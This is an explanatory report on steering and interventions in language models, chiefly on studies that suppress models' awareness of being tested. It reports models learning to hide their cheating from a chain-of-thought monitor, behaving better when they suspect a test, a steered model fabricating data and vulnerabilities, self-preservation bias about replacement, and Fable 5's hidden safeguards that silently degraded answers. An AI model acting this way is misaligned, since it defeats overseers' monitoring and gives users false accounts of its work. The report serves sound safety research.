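This makes the change persistent but doesn't show that the information was removed. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some may remain, and leave for future work whether it can be deliberately extracted. Here too, low test accuracy is evidence only about the model's output.

Training can also teach a model to hide a behavior without stopping it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and penalized it when a second model, the monitor, found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. After enough training, the model still cheated but stopped writing that it meant to. A steering vector applies a change that the experimenter chose, while training reinforces whatever earns the reward, including cheating that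 the monitor misses. The concealment is then part of the model's natural continuation, so there is no intervention to switch off.

### Stopping an answer and redirecting it

When an intervention makes an answer disappear, that is also weak evidence that it acted on the right concept. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) traced which internal features lead Gemma 2 2B to complete prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They then suppressed the features for one answer and amplified those for another, for example to change Austin to Sacramento. As a control, they intervened on the same number of features from the same layers, choosing features unrelated to the concepts.

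| Type of question | Matching features: old answer stopped | Matching features: new answer appeared | Random features: old answer stopped | Random features: new answer appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 31.4% | 83.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 6.7% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 64.4% | 23.5% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 4.4% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

Random features stopped the old answer more often than matching ones in three of the four sets, but they almost never produced the intended new answer. Birardi and Paulo explain that damaging enough of the computation will stop an answer, whatever the damaged features represent. Producing a particular new answer requires features that represent that specific answer, because the intervention has to raise it above every competitor. When they chose the best combination of features and strength for each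 pair, the success rate for state capitals rose to 72.8 percent.

This experiment also suppresses features more strongly than deletion would, because a multiplier of −2 reverses a feature's contribution instead of setting it to zero. Ahmad and colleagues found similar overdoses in ablation experiments. Some answers may have disappeared because of this opposing signal. To show that a vector acts on rivers, a researcher should therefore check whether it can replace the Tagus with another river, as well as whether it can make the Tagus disappear.

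### From a suppressed word to a suppressed intention

A probe that detects "river" while a model writes about trams shows at most that the concept is present. An intention is harder to establish, because it has to guide what the model does. Suppose a model plans to blackmail an executive, and a steering vector keeps the threat out of its text. A probe might still detect blackmail, but that signal could come from the emails in the prompt, so it would not show that the model still has the plan.

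Shih and colleagues' experiment with the edited bit suggests a stricter test. Researchers would first find an internal state that predicts the plan in unsteered runs and confirm that it persists under steering. They would then change the circumstances, for example by making email unavailable, and check whether the model tries another way to reach the same goal. Replacing the state with one for a different goal should change the model's choices to suit the new goal, and deleting the original state should stop the model from pursuing its goal without damaging unrelated abilities. Comparable edits in random directions should not produce either effect.

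If blackmail returns when the vector is switched off, that alone would be weaker evidence that the plan had persisted, because the model may have formed it again from the emails still in its context. To distinguish the two, researchers could replace the emails with harmless ones just before switching the vector off, and recompute the activations that encode them. They would also need to preserve any activations that hold the suppressed plan, which may be difficult because these could be spread over many tokens.

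A steering vector that changes behavior does not necessarily replace one internal aim with another. Shih and colleagues tested vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating from English to Spanish. In the two settings they examined, the effective vectors were 26 and 77 times as large as the natural difference in activation between a prompt with correct examples of the task and one with scrambled examples. Scaled down to the natural size, the vectors had almost no effect. Subtracting a vector a few layers after adding it also removed its task-specific effect, so there was no sign that it had created a lasting, independent state within those layers.

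These vectors induced a task rather than suppressing one, and the experiments covered few tasks. The results still show that a change in output can depend on continued steering, while the model's usual representation of the task plays little part. None of these studies applied the full test to a suppressed plan. The test would be equally relevant to a model's suppressed awareness of being evaluated.

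## Steering away a model's awareness of being tested

Safety tests rest on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. If the model recognizes the test and behaves better because of it, the results make it look safer than it is. This recognition, stated or not, is called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model because it remarked so often that it was being tested. But a model that recognizes a test may still behave badly. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a test by the safety lab Apollo Research in which Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo in its chain of thought, called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and took covert actions anyway.

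Researchers and developers have tried to steer away a model's awareness of being tested to see how it behaves without that awareness. If good behavior depended on recognizing the test, the model's behavior should get worse.

### What a change in behavior would mean

Suppose a model recognizes a share a of its test cases. It misbehaves at one rate in the cases it recognizes and at another in the rest:

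observed rate = a × p_aware + (1 − a) × p_unaware

If steering lowers the share from a to a′, the observed rate changes by:

change = (a − a′) × (p_unaware − p_aware) + D

D stands for everything else the vector does to behavior, such as garbling the text or weakening refusals. The test is informative only if D is small or known.

For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the cases it recognizes as tests and in 50 percent of the others. If it recognizes 90 percent of cases, testers will see misbehavior in 14 percent, and steering that removes all recognition would raise this to 50 percent. If it recognizes only 8 percent, testers will see misbehavior in about 47 percent, and steering can add only about 3 points. A small change after steering can therefore mean either that recognition had little effect on behavior or that the model rarely recognized the tests, in which case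 the unsteered result was already nearly right.

### A planted habit

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a model they had trained to write type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. Type hints are optional labels in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds. The researchers first continued the model's pretraining on two sets of documents, one describing this behavior and the other stating that the model can recognize a certain cue as a sure sign of a test. They then reinforced the use of type hints in evaluation settings through expert iteration, which trains a model on those of its own outputs that show the wanted behavior.

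The trained model wrote type hints more often in evaluation contexts than in deployment contexts. A steering vector made the model behave under evaluation as it would in deployment.

Hua and colleagues built the vector from the original model, before any of this training, so it cannot have encoded the planted link between tests and type hints and must have acted on something the model already represented. Developers could do the same if they have an earlier version of a model that has not yet learned to conceal anything. Evidence from Heidari and colleagues suggests that such vectors carry over between some versions better than others. In two Olmo 3 models, the directions that separate evaluation from deployment were almost identical in all versions after instruction tuning (a cosine of at least 0.998), but their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and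 0.83 in the larger.

The experiment shows that steering can uncover a habit that depends on recognizing a test. It doesn't show whether ordinary models have such habits, because the researchers wrote this dependence into the training documents. Type hints are morally neutral, so a weakened tendency to refuse can't explain the result, but the vector could have produced it just by making the code plainer.

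*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a similar design, with a model trained to produce a marker when it takes a prompt for an evaluation. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset. This worked better than the activation method that steered best without losing performance. Saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. A naturally suspicious model might not believe a statement that it is not being evaluated, since a tester would have an obvious reason to write one.

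### Pushing awareness up and down

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, studied models that had not been deliberately trained to show a particular habit. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, in which one version names a plausible website or organization and the other names an obviously fictional one, such as an address containing "mocktest". An LLM judge marked passages in three models' reasoning that described the request as a possible test. A probe trained on the activations at those passages distinguished them from ordinary reasoning with 93 to 95 percent accuracy.

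They then edited weights instead of activations, so this is strictly a small change to the model and not steering during generation. They took the 800 neurons whose input weights w pointed most nearly along the probe direction m, and added αm to those weights. The input to each neuron becomes:

(w + αm)·x = w·x + α(m·x)

The edit therefore acts most strongly where the activation x already points along the awareness direction. The model reasons more about tests when α is positive and less when it is negative.

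To measure behavior, Abdelnabi and Salem used 150 pairs of harmful tasks that required a tool, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University and from "Test University". They counted any tool call with content as compliance. They measured recognition on the written requests. The table gives percentages.

| Model and edit | Stated recognition of a test | Complied, real name | Complied, fictional name |
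|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, none | 17.7 | 36.2 | 69.7 |
| QwQ-32B, less aware | 0.8 | 28.8 | 53.0 |
| QwQ-32B, more aware | 57.9 | 56.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, none | 22.9 | 20.1 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, less aware | 6.2 | 41.8 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, more aware | 44.7 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, none | 11.7 | 12.0 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, less aware | 0.9 | 9.4 | 15.4 |
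| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, more aware | 27.9 | 27.5 | 40.2 |

Only Qwen3-32B showed the pattern that people usually worry about, complying about twice as often when the edit suppressed its awareness of being tested. The other two models complied more when they were more aware of a test. Their reasoning suggests that this is because a model that thinks a request is an exercise may conclude that a forged transcript will hurt nobody. Before any edit, all three models also complied more often when a request used fictional names rather than real ones. Obviously artificial scenarios can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer.

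Reduced awareness of being tested may not fully explain the Qwen3-32B result. The model's stated recognition fell by about 17 points, while compliance rose by 22 points with real names and by 31 with fictional ones. If recognition was about as common on the tool tasks, removing it could explain at most about 17 points of the rise, even if every affected case had switched from refusal to compliance. The rest would have to come from recognition the model never stated or from other effects of the edit. Increasing awareness also did not reduce compliance, although it should have if awareness were causing refusals. The edits that reduced awareness could be up to five times as strong as those that increased it, which makes side effects more likely.

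The edits did not significantly change how often the judge found that a model had complied with the written requests or with a sample from the safety benchmark HarmBench. Abdelnabi and Salem suspect that the judge was poor at recognizing partial compliance. The evidence that the edits change behavior therefore comes from a single set of tasks.

### Internal, stated and steered awareness

A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues compared recognizing a test with mentioning one in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a direction for each layer from the 16 pairs of prompts that Hua and colleagues had used. The prompts in each pair differ in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, this direction separated ordinary chats from the questions of an honesty benchmark with an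 AUC above 0.7 in every model, while a random direction did not.

Yet the models rarely mentioned a test. For each model, an LLM judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9 percent of 3,000 replies to the honesty questions. The prompts that produced such remarks were not reliably the ones that looked most like evaluations in the model's internal representations. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions.

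This matters for steering because most experiments measure success by counting remarks about tests in the model's output. A vector can remove those remarks without removing the recognition behind them, just as banning the word "river" leaves the concept in the activations. The probe is not conclusive either, because ordinary chats and benchmark questions also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues cite a warning by Devbunova (2026) that such probes may respond to the format of a prompt.

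The researchers steered four of the models. Steering toward the evaluation side raised the judge's average score, on a scale from 0 to 3, by about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-32B gave irregular results and at some settings returned empty replies, which the researchers excluded. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the score, because it was already close to zero.

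The result shows that steering along this direction can make models talk about being tested, much as a chess vector makes them talk about chess, but not that steering the opposite way stops them from recognizing tests or changes any behavior that matters for safety. Heidari and colleagues also used high steering strengths, up to the average size of the activation. Anthropic stopped at about a tenth of that size in its tests, though it steered all layers together and Heidari and colleagues steered one at a time.

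### Developers' tests

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published with the model in April 2026, gives the most detailed account of such a test on a leading model. Anthropic first used an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, to estimate how often the model recognized a test in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior. After removing conversations that mentioned evaluation outright, it found no sign of awareness in 83.0 percent of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4 percent and awareness in 7.6 percent. In most of the turns that showed awareness, the model did not say that it recognized a test. In records of real programming work inside the company, only 7 of about 2,700 turns showed awareness.

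Anthropic built three steering vectors from pairs of prompts. The first contrasted agents that recognize a test with agents that don't, the second contrasted monitored with unmonitored output, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that doesn't. Anthropic subtracted each vector at a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest value that kept garbled output negligible. For comparison, it also steered with vectors from neutral pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

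Subtracting any of the three awareness vectors reduced the model's remarks about testing and moderately increased misbehavior. Cooperation with harmful user requests increased the most. Cooperation with harmful system prompts and deception of users rose less, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. No reply scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even under steering. The steered model also misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without steering. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of the model, so the figures may not hold for the finished model.

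Most turns showed no awareness of being tested, so an average over all conversations could not have risen much, even if there was a large change in the few conversations where recognizing the test mattered. However, Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that evoked the most awareness and the others.

Anthropic had found much the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes two interpretations from the model card. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Or reasoning about whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case that reasoning would protect real users too. Mowshowitz says it should not be so hard to find out which is right. He also reports that steering reduced stated awareness but had little impact on unstated awareness, so the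 experiment may have tested the effect of removing the model's remarks about being tested more than the effect of removing its awareness.

*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), an essay that quotes the Claude Opus 4.7 system card at length, reports that Anthropic repeated the experiment on that model with the same three vectors. The effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger than in previous models, though "still modest overall". Under steering, the model made up data, claimed to be human, and inserted invented vulnerabilities into a codebase after failing to find real ones. Anthropic called the results "moderately concerning" because some of the model's honesty may depend on circumstances that resemble a test.

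The essay goes further and concludes that evaluation awareness sustains part of the model's honesty. That could explain the made-up vulnerabilities, but steered models also invent things for other reasons. For example, models pushed toward a tool call often invented a missing parameter. The made-up vulnerabilities would be good evidence of hidden dishonesty only if neutral vectors of the same size produced clearly fewer of them. Anthropic had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the card with internal discussions. According to the printed review, the staff would have liked more time to explain the evaluation-awareness results.

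Evaluation awareness persisted in later models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates the model's evaluation awareness. It adds that the evaluating models come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic reports significantly more stated awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 5 than in prior models.

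### A null result on self-preservation

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the method of Hua and colleagues to a model's advice about its own replacement. The model is given the benchmark scores of a deployed system and a better candidate, and recommends whether to switch. It plays the deployed system in one version of each scenario and the candidate in the other. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the deployed system when it plays that system and switching when it plays the candidate.

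Some chains of thought suspected a test. If such suspicions made the models look less self-interested, suppressing them should have raised the rate.

| Model and steering | Self-preservation rate | Replies that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, none | 56.7% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, less aware | 56.2% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, more aware | 39.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, none | 33.2% | 1.0% |
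| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, less aware | 22.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, more aware | 27.0% | 1.3% |

The rate did not rise in either model, and the researchers conclude that evaluation awareness had not distorted their measurements. For Nemotron, this is reasonable with respect to stated awareness, since there was almost none to remove. But the keyword count could not show whether steering had removed any awareness the model did not state. The Qwen model's rate varied so much (±14.9 points without steering) that neither change is strong evidence.

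Steering Nemotron the other way, toward test awareness, is more informative. It lowered the self-preservation rate by 17 points, so the model may well give more disinterested advice when it suspects a test. But mentions of a test rose by only 4.4 points. Each scenario has two replies, so even if every added mention occurred in a different scenario and made a self-serving pair of answers fair, that would explain only about 9 of the 17 points. Unstated awareness or a side effect of the vector could account for the rest.

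Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been a better model for checking whether recognizing a test lowers the self-preservation rate. It mentioned a test in 9.4 percent of replies and had a self-preservation rate of only 12.7 percent. However, the researchers could not steer it, so they could not tell whether the low rate reflected its usual behavior or its recognition of the test.

### Hidden disposition or weakened judgment

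If a model misbehaves more when steered, the vector may have uncovered a disposition that tests normally miss. Or it may have damaged the model's ability to recognize harmful requests or its tendency to refuse them. How well an experiment can separate these explanations depends largely on its controls.

| Experiment | Compared with | Guard against damaged output |
|---|---|---|
| Abdelnabi and Salem | Unedited model, opposite edit | Limits on α |
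| Heidari and colleagues | Unsteered model, opposite push; random directions for the probe only | Empty replies excluded |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Unsteered model, vectors from neutral sentence pairs | Strength capped at 0.1 |
| *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* | Unsteered model, opposite push | None reported |

Anthropic's neutral vectors, the best of these controls, had smaller or nonsignificant effects, so a general disturbance of the activations is unlikely to explain the rise in misuse. But they can't rule out a more specific side effect. A vector for test awareness may overlap with a model's wariness of the user, because a single thought often expresses both. For example, Abdelnabi and Salem's judge labelled "Perhaps the user is testing my compliance with such requests" as evaluation awareness, and the model then resolves to refuse. In one Mythos Preview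 conversation, a simulated user pressed the model to buy weapons-grade uranium, and the activation verbalizer described a safety evaluation "with escalating user manipulation". If a vector removes that suspicion, the model may become more trusting of everyone, including real people with bad intentions. This would explain why the Mythos Preview card shows a clear rise in cooperation with misuse and little change in deception. It explains the vulnerabilities that Opus 4.7 invented less well.

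*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that these vectors are specific. The researchers steered GPT-OSS-20B with features related to scheming and with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Both kinds of steering increased evaluation awareness by a similar amount. The researchers discarded settings at which more than 10 percent of the model's code was invalid, so the increase probably wasn't caused by a general breakdown in the model's output. If adding sycophancy increases evaluation awareness, subtracting evaluation awareness may also make a model less likely to behave as the tester expects, which alone could change its scores.

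Editing a model's written reasoning, rather than its activations, also provides some evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which covert behavior increased when researchers removed passages about being evaluated. It decreased when they inserted such passages from another transcript into reasoning that had none. This supports the view that recognizing a test influences behavior. Neither edit had a complete effect, and the speaker suggests that the model may weigh several goals or that the visible passages may not reflect all of its awareness. Inserting text is also an imperfect method because a model may respond to a sentence it didn't write and later drop it.

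A stricter experiment would be to steer the model on harmful requests from real use. If the model hardly ever suspects a test there, the first term of the formula is close to zero, and any increase in cooperation must be a side effect of the vector. If it does suspect a test, that suspicion also protects real users, which is Anthropic's milder reading. Anthropic's figure of 7 turns in 2,700 doesn't settle this because it comes from ordinary programming work, and the company notes that awareness could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. A hidden disposition should also be visible without steering, since the model would already cooperate more with real misuse that it believes is real than with comparable requests in a test.

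## Evidence from released products

A released product can handle millions of requests from users, rather than prompts written by researchers. But companies publish few measurements of how steering affects the responses, and users normally can't compare them with those of an unsteered copy of the model.

Structured output is probably the most common form of steering in daily use. Developers turn it on when a program has to read the model's reply, for example to fill in a booking form. The evidence on how much it harms the model's replies comes mainly from the experiments with JSON and grammars. Companies have said more about a one-day demonstration, a watermark and a set of hidden safeguards.

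### Golden Gate Claude

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic already offered to customers. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Two days after the paper appeared, Anthropic let the public use a version of the model with that feature turned up. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the company had changed only the model's activations and had used no hidden instructions or fine-tuning. The demonstration stayed online for 24 hours.

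Anthropic's own examples are coherent. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. Users also got much worse replies. *Golden Gate Claude* (Willison, 2024) reproduces the reply that the programmer Simon Willison got when he asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The ingredients included baked bricks and a gallon of seawater, and one step contained the non-word "divtain". When another user asked for the rules of rugby, the model said that the field is 1.7 miles long, about the length of the bridge, and that teams score points for spans and suspension cables. The replies were still laid out as a recipe and a list of rules, but facts about the bridge had replaced most of the content.

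*Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024) reports one user's complaint that the model misread questions as well as changing the subject. Anthropic later acknowledged that its method applied steering to the user's question as well as the reply. If the demonstration worked the same way, the model processed a distorted version of the question.

In some replies, the model commented on its own digressions. A reading-group page, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, reproduces one such reply about baking a cake. The model first wrote about the bridge, then wrote that there was no cake there and that it should not be picturing the bridge. Two steps later, it wrote about connecting pieces of cake to the road. It corrected itself several more times before ending with three ordinary steps for mixing, baking and icing a cake.

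The off-topic text itself could have triggered these corrections, as with the restarts that McKenzie and colleagues later measured in a steered Llama model. The user had apparently complained too, because the reply begins with a promise to try again and later mentions the user's advice. The strengthened feature may even have made such remarks more likely, since a sentence about avoiding the bridge still mentions the bridge.

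The model also gave false reasons for mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. In *golden gate claude, round 1* (2024), a user called riceissa asked why it kept doing this. It replied that it did not, and that its first reply had not mentioned the bridge, although that reply had welcomed the user to the Golden Gate Bridge. It then attributed a later mention to whimsy. When riceissa proposed a game in which the model could not mention the bridge or San Francisco, it lost three times and finally wrote that it could not resist.

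That admission is closer to the truth than the denial, but it is weak evidence of self-knowledge because it came after repeated accusations and the model tended to agree with whatever the user had just written. Even its denial began with "You're absolutely right". Users are more likely to post strange replies than dull ones, so these transcripts show what the steered model could do but not how often it did so.

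### The range in which quality held

Five months later, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic measured the side effects of steering in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). They steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They tested general knowledge with MMLU and medical knowledge with PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was about the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

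Steering may degrade written replies at lower strengths than it degrades multiple-choice accuracy. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) shows how the model completed the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" under a feature for awareness of gender bias. Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a strength of 5, it wrote that she answered politely and added a short explanation of why people often call nurses "she". At 12, it discussed the number of men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence, and ended with the garbled "in't we?". This is only one example, but the reply at 5 had already begun to drift from the request, while multiple-choice scores at that strength still looked normal.

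Even within the safe range, features had effects that were not obvious from their labels. Raising the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10 percent and age bias by 13 percent. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 points, while a feature that responds to the idea of immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 4 points. By contrast, a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced age bias by 17 percent and disability bias by 7 percent with no loss of accuracy on the bias test.

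Prompts had similar side effects. When instructed to generally oppose abortion, the model chose anti-immigration answers 51 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent when instructed to generally support abortion rights. Some of these links between opinions may therefore come from training text in which the opinions occur together. If so, a more precise vector would not remove them. The researchers concluded that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

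In *Eiffel Tower Llama*, dlouapre later tried to reproduce the bridge demonstration on an open Llama model and also found a narrow usable range. The best strength was about half the typical size of the layer's activations, though this scale differs from Anthropic's.

### A watermark that preserves the distribution

Text watermarking can intervene in token choice without pushing a model off its natural continuation. It leaves a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognize the model's output later. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google uses in its Gemini chatbot.

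The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a random-looking number, called a seed. The seed determines a score of 0 or 1 for every token. The software then draws two candidates from the model's distribution and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie. The full method is a knockout tournament with about 30 rounds, each with its own scores. Someone with the key can recompute the scores for a text and average them. Watermarked text scores higher on average than other text.

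Suppose the text so far is "Lisbon lies on the", and the model gives "Tagus" a probability of 80 percent and "Atlantic" 20 percent. In a single round with two candidates, "Tagus" loses to a higher-scoring "Atlantic" unless both draws are "Tagus", which has a probability of 0.8² = 0.64. If "Tagus" has the higher score, it wins unless both draws are "Atlantic", which gives 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The four combinations of scores are equally likely over random seeds:

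| Score of "Tagus" | Score of "Atlantic" | "Tagus" wins, two candidates | "Tagus" wins, three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 96% | 99.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 64% | 51.2% |
| Average | | 80% | 77.6% |

With two candidates, the average is exactly the model's own probability, and this holds for any starting probability p:

½p + ¼(1 − (1 − p)²) + ¼p² = p

With three candidates, the average drops to 77.6 percent, so the watermark shifts the distribution. Dathathri and colleagues call the two versions non-distortionary and distortionary. In both, every candidate comes from the model's own distribution, so the watermark never selects a token that the model could not have sampled without it. When one token is almost certain, the candidates are usually identical, and the watermark can rarely change the choice.

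A watermark that preserves each token's average probability can still change the probability of whole replies. If the same four tokens occur twice in a reply, they produce the same seed and the same preferences, which can cause loops. The software therefore skips the watermark when it has already used a four-token context in that reply. This keeps each reply's probability the same too, on average over random keys.

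Separate replies can still become more alike. Google's secret key doesn't change at random for each user, so if two people ask the same question, the watermark may favor the same tokens in both replies. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge some loss of variety between replies. Stricter settings could avoid this, but they make the watermark harder to detect and need more computation.

To test the watermark on real requests, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million replies, the watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percent higher and its thumbs-down rate was 0.02 percent lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

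This is the strongest product evidence on steering and text quality, because random assignment provides the control that the Golden Gate transcripts lack. But the rates cover only the responses that users rated, presumably fewer than the full 20 million. A thumbs-up is also a poor test of factual accuracy, since a user who doesn't know the answer can't spot a plausible error. A smaller study addressed this by having raters compare an open seven-billion-parameter Gemma model's answers to 3,000 questions. It found no significant difference in correctness, relevance, coherence, helpfulness or overall quality.

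The distortionary version of SynthID-Text is easier to detect than the non-distortionary one but lowers text quality somewhat. Dathathri and colleagues compared it with Soft Red List, an earlier watermark that makes a changing set of tokens less likely, much as a logit penalty does. For the same effect on perplexity, distortionary SynthID-Text was much easier to detect than Soft Red List, but perplexity alone doesn't show how either watermark affects readers. The live test covered only the non-distortionary version, so its result does not extend to watermarks that shift the distribution.

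### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards intended to make it worse at helping users develop frontier language models, such as by building training systems or designing specialized chips. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests without telling the user that the safeguards applied, whereas flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology visibly went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

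Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic described plans to limit the model's effectiveness through methods such as prompt changes, steering vectors or light fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Only the steering vectors count as steering in this report's sense, and the card did not include a separate figure for them.

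Anthropic explains in the revised version of its *System Card* (2026) that it restricts such help because it worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but some people would ignore that rule.

Critics objected mostly to the secrecy. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), argued that the damage would spread far beyond the affected requests, because anyone who got an odd answer about machine learning could suspect sabotage. He thought visibly switching models in ten times as many cases would do less harm.

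Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours. According to the card's June 11 changelog, flagged requests now fall back to an Opus model. Claude's apps show users which model answered. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a reason and can choose to have another model answer instead.

In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take time to build because they have to withstand users' probing. It could target invisible ones more narrowly and release them quickly with few false alarms. The company called its choice of invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff", apologized, and warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests at first. Its reasoning has some merit, because when the fallback is visible, a user trying to evade the safeguard can see whether each new wording has worked. Mowshowitz accepted that reasoning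 and Anthropic's wish to keep rivals from using the model. He also noted that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, but he still considered the hidden safeguards unacceptable.

The card's one finding about side effects is that early prototypes of the hidden safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures in Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. The model also showed apparent distress. Anthropic reports that the version it launched did not increase apparent distress. This doesn't establish that the reasoning failures had stopped, and the card doesn't identify which method caused them.

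Users could not have found the missing information themselves. The safeguards were supposed to make replies less useful while keeping their helpful tone, so a fluent, relevant answer did not show that the safeguards were off. Asking the model would not have settled the question either, because steered models readily give false reasons. According to Mowshowitz, many people on social media insisted that the true rate was far above 0.03 percent, but they had no way to check.

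The performance lost to a visible fallback is easier to measure. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, while Mythos 5, which didn't have the same restrictions, scored 88.0 percent. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.8 took over after a safety refusal in 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts.
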